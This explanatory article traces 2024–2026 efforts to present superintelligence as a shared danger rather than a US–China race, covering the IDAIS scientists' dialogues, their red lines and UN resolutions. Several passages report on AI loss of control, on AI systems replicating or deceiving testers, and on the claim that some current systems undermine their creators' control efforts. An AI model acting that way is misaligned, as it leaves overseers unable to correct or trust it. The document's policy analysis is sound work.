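# Efforts to Present Superintelligence as a Risk to All Humanity, 2024–2026

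## A shared danger or a national race: the question in early 2024

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform all humans at almost every cognitive task. Between 2024 and 2026, scientists, campaigners, religious leaders and some governments tried to present it as a danger to all people that states would have to address together. Their efforts ranged from small meetings of Chinese and Western scientists to petitions, United Nations resolutions and, late in 2026, declarations by governments. Officials in Washington and Beijing mostly discussed advanced AI as a race between the two countries.

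This meaning of superintelligence is close to the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The *Statement* describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Many authors in 2024 wrote instead about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI about as capable as a person across the full range of mental work. They used the two terms loosely, and some thought AGI would soon lead to superintelligence.

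Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British government, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the standard rises as models improve, a model that met it in 2023 was ordinary by 2026.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition but adds that even a permanent loss would not always mean extinction, because people might survive in a world where they no longer mattered much. The definition in *The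 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them and people passively ceding control, for instance as AI gradually gains influence over the economy and government.

### Who is threatened, and by whom?

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about what the danger is. Framing means choosing and arranging facts so that a matter looks like a particular kind of problem. The quickest way to tell framings of advanced AI apart is to ask who is threatened, and by what. In the shared-threat framing, the technology threatens all people, which leads to restraint that states agree on. In the rivalry framing, a nation that gets the technology first threatens another nation, which leads to speed and secrecy.

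Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains the process using the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. Someone with standing declares that the existence of something valued is under threat and asks for steps that ordinary politics would not allow. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. The outcome depends on persuasion, and an audience may dismiss a real threat or accept an imaginary one, so calling a warning securitization does not mean it is false.

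The valued thing under threat is usually a nation, but it can also be humanity. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a framework for security policy built around human survival. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Sears later found in historical work that earlier attempts to unite states against a common threat had failed mainly because great powers saw the danger primarily in terms of national security and put their own power ahead of humanity's safety. One possible explanation, from Buzan and Wæver, is that humanity lacks the clearly defined opponent that strengthens a nation's sense of itself.

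The two framings can lead to the same policy. A government might force AI companies to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) purely to keep them from China. This would also make the weights harder for terrorists to steal, which would make everyone a little safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point to biological weapons, where states first gave up their programmes for reasons of national interest and only later negotiated a convention. They argue that national measures may open the way to cooperation if a government fears the technology itself, but tend to hinder cooperation if it fears losing to a rival.

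Framing has limits as an explanation, though. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that securitization theory is good at explaining how AI reached the security agenda but poor at explaining what institutions then do about it. Chinese authorities, for example, treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and regulate accordingly.

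### The high point of 2023

Efforts to present AI as a shared threat were most successful in 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a much shorter text, a single sentence asking the world to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and also Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were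 building the systems. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, which gave the purpose as opening up discussion of risks that people found difficult to voice. The Center for AI Safety later said that the March letter called for a specific policy on a clear timetable, while its own sentence was meant to establish that a consensus about the risk existed. Because the sentence prescribed nothing, it was easier to sign, but also easier for governments to agree with and not act on.

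Governments took up similar language at a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They also affirmed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and resolved to keep cooperating. People who wanted Washington and Beijing to describe the danger in the same words could now cite a text that both governments had endorsed.

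The agreement was weaker than the list of signatories suggests. The declaration required no specific action, and it let each country classify risks according to "national circumstances". On the second day, a smaller group discussed the testing of new models with the leading companies. Although the United States and China had agreed on a description of the problem, the participants listed in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) include the United States and ten AI companies, but not China.

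### The turn to rivalry in 2024

The rivalry framing was older than the summit. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts by American government bodies, technical experts and news media, and counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that finished its work in 2021. Military themes made up 10.67 per cent of the coded passages in that report and regulation 3.34 per cent. The corresponding figures for President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. These figures show that both vocabularies were in official use before 2024, but not which outlook prevailed in Washington, because the sample is small and the two documents served different purposes.

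In 2024, prominent voices began to tie the rivalry to superintelligence itself. On 4 June Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on the team responsible for controlling AI smarter than people, released a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". According to Kannegieter's (2024) summary in the legal journal *Lawfare*, Aschenbrenner expected AGI as soon as 2027, on assumptions that Kannegieter thought needed far more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also predicted, in the chapter summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner concluded that superintelligence is a matter of national security, "and the United States must win". Aschenbrenner was by then founding an investment firm focused on AGI and so was not a disinterested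 observer, though the argument has to be judged on its merits.

The second example came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. On 19 November, the commission submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members had approved. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". By the second half of that definition, the commissioners were asking for superintelligence. The two measures they spelled out were long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top-priority defence rating for the supplies the project would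 need, neither of which concerned keeping control of the resulting system.

The turn toward a national race was not complete, since an essay and an advisory report are not government policy. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a study published that July, cites many American officials and experts who took catastrophic risks seriously, including loss of control. Four senators from both parties, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, wanted the government to work out how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be. But support for competition was growing in both parties. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners the following February, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration intended much regulation.

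Some people moved between the framings. In 2025, less than two years after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence about extinction, its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote a paper with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. According to the centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the paper presented superintelligence as inescapably a national security matter.

### The case for each framing

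The argument that superintelligence threatens everyone starts from the fact that nobody has shown how to reliably control a system much more capable than its supervisors. If such a system escaped control, people in every country would be in danger, and the country that built it might well suffer first, so winning the race would be worth nothing. Racing also makes such an accident more likely, because each side skips precautions for fear of the other and neither can safely slow down alone. Only a joint limit removes that pressure. Many specialists take the danger seriously. Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* cites a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning authors in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. These figures are opinions rather than measurements,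 but a government would not ignore such odds from engineers in other fields.

The strongest case for rivalry accepts most of this. Aschenbrenner agrees that controlling superhuman AI is an unsolved and dangerous problem, but argues that falling behind is dangerous too. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own soldiers. He expects AI systems that automate research to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, perhaps even against nuclear weapons. Once both governments understood this, he argues, a treaty would be unstable, because either could break out of it and win before the other reacted. He also thinks China could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing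 American algorithms. He concludes that the safest course is for democracies to hold a comfortable lead and use part of it to make their systems safe, since a country could stop for six months to do this if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead.

The disagreement therefore rests largely on two predictions. The first is whether rivals could ever check that the other side was keeping an agreement. In 2024 no state had tried this for the training of AI models, and Aschenbrenner's pessimism was at least as well founded as the opposite view. The second is whether a country in the lead would stop to be careful. Here the rivalry case looks weaker than its advocates suppose. The United States built the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and carried on after learning that Germany was nowhere near having it. A government that has spent years telling its public that national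 survival depends on being first will find it hard to announce a pause.

### Four levels of traction

Although appeals of this kind are easy to count, they are hard to assess. A useful measure is traction, which describes an appeal's effect on governments and has four levels. For example, a group of scientists might ask states to make companies test every frontier model for loss of control before releasing it.

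| Level | What counts | Example for the scientists' demand |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials or legislators notice the appeal and respond to it | A parliamentary committee invites the scientists to testify |
| Official wording | A government puts the idea into a text it stands behind | A summit declaration names loss of control as a risk that testing should address |
| Political commitment | A government promises a definite action, without legal force | Ten states pledge to open testing centres by a given date |
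| Binding rule | A law, treaty or order requires or forbids something | A statute bans the release of untested models and sets a fine |

Most of what happened at Bletchley belongs on the second level, official wording. Twenty-eight countries could accept the phrase about catastrophic harm because it required nothing of them. The leaders went a step further by asking for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, a modest political commitment that governments kept. Bengio and colleagues have since delivered two editions, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries for the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States.

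Biden's executive order reached the fourth level. It required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and their test results, a duty that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to normal practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, so even a binding rule may not last. Nor does a high level show who brought the measure about, because a government can have its own reasons for adopting a measure that campaigners asked for. The scale also applies to the other side's appeals. The commissioners who asked for a new Manhattan Project had the attention of Congress and the standing of an official body, but their recommendation did not commit Congress or the president to building anything.

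## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2025

In October 2023, about two weeks before governments met at Bletchley Park, a small group of Chinese and Western scientists held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. At these meetings, researchers from rival countries agree on a written statement about the dangers of advanced AI and then present it to policymakers. Later dialogues took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

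Four computer scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell worked in North America, Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the series. The forum began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and was independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

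Roughly 20 to 30 people signed each of the first four statements. Computer science professors are the largest group of signatories. The rest include other AI researchers, scholars of law and international relations, a few company heads, some former officials and the organisers' staff. Geoffrey Hinton missed the Oxford meeting but signed the next three statements.

### How unofficial talks can reach governments

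Track II talks are unofficial discussions between experts from rival countries. The participants may know ministers well, but they speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 talks also include some officials, who take part unofficially.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, explained how the format could work for AI. Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the paper shows what the organisers hoped for and is not an outside assessment. Participants begin by analysing a problem together instead of bargaining over it, which is easier with a technical question than with national policy. A rule against revealing who said what lets them speak freely. Guest, Aird and Heide expected much of the influence to come from participants returning home and talking privately to the companies, universities and ministries that already trust them. A public statement with signatures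 from both countries also makes it harder for either government to assume that its rival will ignore safety and to use that as an excuse to ignore it too.

The dialogues were modeled on the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Guest and colleagues cite historical work that credits the conferences with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pugwash also had trouble being heard. Much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks.

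The dialogues follow only part of this advice. Guest and colleagues suggested meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and possibly withholding some participants' names from the public. IDAIS has met twice in China and publishes its signatories' names. The statements carry weight mainly because of who signed them, but publishing the names also exposes the signatories to criticism at home.

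### Oxford and Beijing: the red lines

The Oxford group published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. It describes AI as a possible existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, printed the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also asked those developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They proposed "clear red lines", without specifying them, and wanted operators to be obliged to shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it.

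The Beijing dialogue of 10 and 11 March 2024 supplied a list. A red line in this sense is an AI behaviour or use that states should prohibit outright, whoever is responsible. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and helped. This also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, and so bears on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A laboratory whose staff approved and assisted each step would stay within the rule.
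- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not say how much influence would be undue.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
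- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

Enforcing the other lines depends on the ban on deception. Regulators test whether a model can copy itself or help build a weapon, and those tests prove little if the model can fool the testers. Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a developer could breach one before any harm occurred. That suits a policy of prevention, but it makes the lines harder for companies to accept, because a model that can break into a computer can also use that skill to find flaws for the owner to repair.

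For enforcement, the signatories wanted each country to immediately begin registering large models and training runs. Regulators would then adopt matching requirements, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines.

### Venice: three proposals

The best-known phrase in the series comes from the third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that, because the risks are global, states must recognise AI safety as "a global public good". The Oxford statement had already used these words in English, but its Chinese version used a looser phrase, a common interest of the whole world. The Venice statement used the economists' term in Chinese as well. Applying the shared-threat framing,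 the signatories also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

One of their three proposals was for agreements on emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger an agreed response.

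The signatories also proposed a safety assurance framework, because the red lines listed in Beijing would be of little use if nobody noticed a model approaching them. The framework would set early-warning thresholds at levels of capability that suggest a model may be near a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and states could require experts to approve it before training continued. Monitoring would continue after release, because tests give only a coarse picture of a model and systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact with one another.

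The remaining proposal was to fund research into verification, or ways to check that another party is keeping an agreement. States would first use these methods to check what developers told them, and later to check each other. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Aschenbrenner had argued three months earlier that a treaty between rivals would be unstable, and this proposal was the closest the Venice group came to answering him. The signatories said that states had made agreements in the past once they trusted the means of checking compliance, but did not claim that the methods they proposed already existed.

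Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement strong on what to do but "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might come about. The criticism is fair if the statement is read on its own, since it mentions loss of control and malicious use without describing either, but it refers readers to the Beijing list for details.

### Shanghai and London: dangers already present

The Shanghai dialogue of 22 to 25 July 2025 was about deception and human control. According to the *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, much of the dialogue's statement repeated earlier ones, but those had mostly placed the risks in the future. The signatories now wrote, with examples, that some existing systems showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

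They asked developers to test advanced models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards. They asked states to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on measures added later. The demand for verifiable red lines combined the Beijing list with the Venice research programme. The Oxford group had asked for sufficient human control nearly two years earlier, although Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* called the statement "the first global call" to keep AI under human control.

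A fifth dialogue took place in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, co-hosted by the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, contains the statement in both languages. The signatories' main concern was people using AI to attack others. They expected non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought biological misuse would soon follow. They wanted governments and developers to agree, through a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They treated loss of control mainly as a later risk, and said the cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it.

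The change of subject makes political sense, because terrorists and criminals give the United States and China a more conventional common enemy than a technology does. The signatories said the two countries had a particular responsibility to coordinate. But the statement also shows how little the earlier ones had restrained anyone. In 2024 the Beijing group had said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. By 2026 the London group was reporting that some frontier systems could perform offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks.

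### Testing the public-good claim

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as international examples. A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe fits the definition, because even a country that did nothing to reduce the risk would be safer. The methods for reducing it fit less well, because a company can keep a safety technique secret or sell it only to selected customers.

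The label matters in practice because of free-riding. Each country pays for its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone, so each may do too little. Whether that happens depends on how different countries' precautions combine. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost each of two countries 100, and precautions cost each of them 6.

In one version, each country's laboratories are a separate source of accidents. The risk is 10 per cent if neither country takes precautions, 6 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if both do. In the other version, the risk falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent only if both take precautions. A country's expected loss is the risk multiplied by 100, plus 6 if it takes precautions.

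| What the two countries do | A country's expected loss if precautions help separately | A country's expected loss if only joint precautions help |
|---|---|---|
| Both take precautions | 8 | 8 |
| It neglects them, its rival takes them | 6 | 10 |
| It takes them, its rival neglects them | 12 | 16 |
| Neither takes precautions | 10 | 10 |

When each country's precautions help regardless of what the other does, a country always does better by neglecting them. If its rival is careful, it loses 6 by neglecting precautions and 8 by taking them. If its rival is careless, it loses 10 by neglecting them and 12 by taking them. Both countries therefore neglect precautions and lose 10 each, although they would lose only 8 each if both were careful. Verification does not solve this problem, because a country that knows its rival is careful still does better by neglecting precautions. An agreement would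 need to penalize neglect by more than 2, and the market restrictions that the Beijing and Venice groups proposed could serve as the penalty.

When precautions help only if both countries take them, a country that is sure its rival will take them prefers to do the same, because its loss is 8 with precautions and 10 without. Doubt about the rival is the obstacle, because a country that takes precautions alone loses 16. On these numbers, a country should take precautions if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the other will. Good verification can provide that confidence, so no penalty for neglecting precautions is necessary.

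Accidental loss of control looks more like the first version, since each country's laboratories add to the risk. The kind of misuse that worried the London group looks more like the second, because a terrorist who finds one country's models well guarded can turn to the other's. A treaty on misuse might therefore hold with inspections alone, while a treaty on loss of control would also need sanctions.

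The result also depends on how much governments think they could lose. If each country would lose more than 150 in a catastrophe, each would take precautions for its own sake whatever the other did, even where precautions help separately. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call such states a "privileged group". For them, a scientific warning could change policy without any treaty, by persuading a government that it had underestimated its own losses. But the table leaves out any reward for winning the race. If getting ahead of a careful rival were worth more than 2 to the country that neglected precautions, that country would gain from neglecting them even where only joint precautions help, and verification would again be insufficient. Aschenbrenner's argument applies here, since he expected the reward to be enormous.

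Blomquist and colleagues also see drawbacks to the label. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can obscure the responsibility of the few companies and states that build frontier AI. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a government may be reluctant to share it with a rival. Poorer countries may fear that safety rules will limit their use of AI for development. Several of the paper's many co-authors have signed IDAIS statements, so these doubts come from people friendly to the idea.

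### Traction with governments

The dialogues have attracted high-level attention. In Beijing the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Concordia AI reported that around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official accounts of those meetings mention safety and human control but do not specify which risks the participants discussed. In Venice, after the scientists had drafted the statement, they were joined by policymakers and former heads of state, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed it. The organisers report no comparable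 meeting with serving American officials at any of the first four dialogues.

Some signatories already had ties to government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Fu Ying as a former vice minister of foreign affairs and Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2025, both of them and Yao gained a larger role when China created its counterpart to the West's AI safety institutes. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two signatories of the Shanghai statement from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that helps write the country's AI standards. The Venice signatories included a senior official of Singapore's digital regulator and the chair of the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI.

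It is harder to show that governments adopted the ideas. Zhang, one of the conveners, said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy, but named no law or regulation. FAR.AI published the remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in a footnote, which shows attention to the statements but not that governments adopted their ideas.

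The term "red lines" has spread beyond the dialogues, and its meaning has sometimes changed. Two months after the Beijing dialogue, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, told the AI Seoul Summit that agreement on international red lines was urgently needed, and in September 2025 a much larger campaign made them its central demand. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-host of that month's dialogue, published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The framework closely resembles the Beijing and Venice statements, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director had already proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after Beijing and before Venice, so the dialogues and the laboratory may have borrowed from each other.

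At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened the day after the 2025 dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be an international public good. China Daily (2025) attributed to Bengio the view that "AI products" should be global public goods. Both meant access to the technology, which countries without it want, whereas the Venice group had used "public good" to mean protection from it. A government can endorse the phrase in the sense of access without accepting any limit on its laboratories.

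Chinese leaders did speak about control, but the dialogues were only one of several ways the concern could have reached them. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for measures to "forestall loss of control". China had already endorsed the Bletchley text on "unintended issues of control" in 2023. At the 2025 conference, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned of loss of control, though he had signed none of the first four statements. On the four-level scale, the dialogues clearly reached the level of attention and may have contributed to official wording. The record links no government commitment or rule to them.

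### Objections and replies

One complaint is that the participants do not represent their field. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to invite people who want to solve the problem and will engage constructively, so agreement among participants is to be expected and is weak evidence of what scientists in general think. The first four lists of signatories include nobody who gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek as an employer, and no institution in Africa, Latin America or India. Supporters can answer that a dialogue is not a poll, and that surveys of AI researchers show widespread concern. That is a reasonable defence of the warnings, but a weaker defence of detailed proposals, such as devoting a third of research budgets to safety, which the surveys did not cover.

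The participants also have no mandate to commit a government to anything, and officials may resent private citizens who appear to be conducting foreign policy. But the lack of a mandate is the point of the format, because people who cannot make concessions can explore ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to offer something. The process can go only so far unless officials take over, and the scientists could not control whether the American and Chinese governments would do so in talks of their own.

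Sceptics in the West doubt how freely the Chinese participants can speak. Guest and colleagues concede that the Chinese participants probably have closer ties to government on average than the Americans, and that this may limit what they say. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues call a quasi-government organisation with state funding, as partner for the second dialogue. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position. A Chinese signature is therefore weaker evidence of personal conviction than a Canadian one, but it is better evidence that the authorities tolerate the message, which may matter more for reaching the Chinese government.

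Another fear is that American or Chinese researchers will give away technical secrets. Because safety and capability overlap, a frank discussion of how to control a model could reveal how to build a better one. Guest and colleagues think the added danger is small, because researchers who want to share such findings can already publish them, and those who do not are likely to be especially careful around rivals. They still recommend rules against sharing technical details. The published statements deal almost entirely with policy, but they do not record informal conversations.

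Guest and colleagues raised a further worry that is more awkward for the shared-threat framing as a whole. To convince officials that AI could cause a catastrophe, scientists have to convince them that it will be extremely powerful, and some listeners will conclude that their own country should get it first. Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people in policy and research react this way. They recommended keeping conversations on accidents and away from military uses. The London dialogue moved partly in the opposite direction by emphasizing cyberattacks and pathogens.

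## UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, 2024–2025

The scientists at the International Dialogues could only ask governments to recognise a shared danger. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each, was the body in which the most governments could do so together. Its resolutions on AI are non-binding recommendations. Between March 2024 and August 2025 the Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI, and no state voted against any of them. None mentions superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. The Assembly's separate resolutions on military AI were much more explicit about human control, and states were divided in the votes on them.

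### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265), which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. It is mainly about how AI can help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, education and similar matters.

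The preamble lists what could go wrong if people design or use AI improperly or maliciously. Most of the list concerns slower development, wider gaps between rich and poor countries, discrimination, unreliable information and loss of privacy. The last item is a greater risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". This is the resolution's closest reference to catastrophe, and it does not indicate how large an accident might be.

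Human oversight appears once, in a passage on transparency that gives the review of automated decisions as an example. Such review would help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, because a person could reconsider the case. But review works only if people can still overrule the system, so it does not address loss of control.

The resolution's strongest passage resembles a red line. The Assembly called on states not to use any AI system that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for those rights. A lawyer could argue that a system able to kill everyone would fail this test, since people have a right to life. But nothing else in the resolution supports that reading, and the passage covers only the use of a system, while most of the Beijing scientists' red lines concerned a system's capabilities.

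The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used stronger language than the resolution's text when she introduced it. She said AI posed "existential, universal challenges", as quoted in SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her example was deepfakes that could damage political debate, so she meant a threat to democracy, not human survival.

China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building means giving poorer countries the training, equipment and knowledge to develop and use AI themselves. The resolution replaces the earlier text's list of harms with "potential risks and challenges" and omits human oversight. It copies most of the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy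 AI word for word, but leaves out the requirement that such systems preserve privacy.

The United States supported China's resolution, which had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans and said he hoped for closer cooperation, but he also criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI. The two governments could evidently agree at the UN when the subject was access to AI, even while competing over the technology elsewhere.

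### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. AI is the last of the Compact's five objectives, after subjects such as internet access and data. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the Compact's AI provisions the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of AI (*Global Digital Compact*, 2024).

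Of the four civilian texts, the Compact comes closest to describing a shared threat. In it, governments recognised that emerging technologies were creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". The text mentions human oversight three times. Governments promised to promote "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems", but did not define "robust" or say who would do the overseeing. They also committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, and left the details for later.

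### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Assembly settled those details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, again without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats, although their countries build most frontier AI.

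The Panel's main task is to write an annual report summarising and analysing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also write briefs on particular themes. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

The Panel presents its report at the other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet there for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Human oversight is one of the topics, along with human rights, open-source software and the needs of developing countries. Each meeting results in a summary by its two chairs. Both bodies depend on the UN's existing resources and on donations, and the Assembly may reconsider their terms in its 2027–28 session.

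| Text | Loss of control | Human oversight | Catastrophic risk | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Absent | Once, with review of automated decisions as the example | Absent; nearest wording is "accidents and compound threats" | Absent |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent; "potential risks and challenges" | Absent |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Absent | Three times, once as "robust" | Absent; nearest wording is "new risks for humanity" | Absent |
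| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Absent | Once, as a topic for the Dialogue | Absent; "risks" in general | Absent |

### How negotiators arrived at this wording

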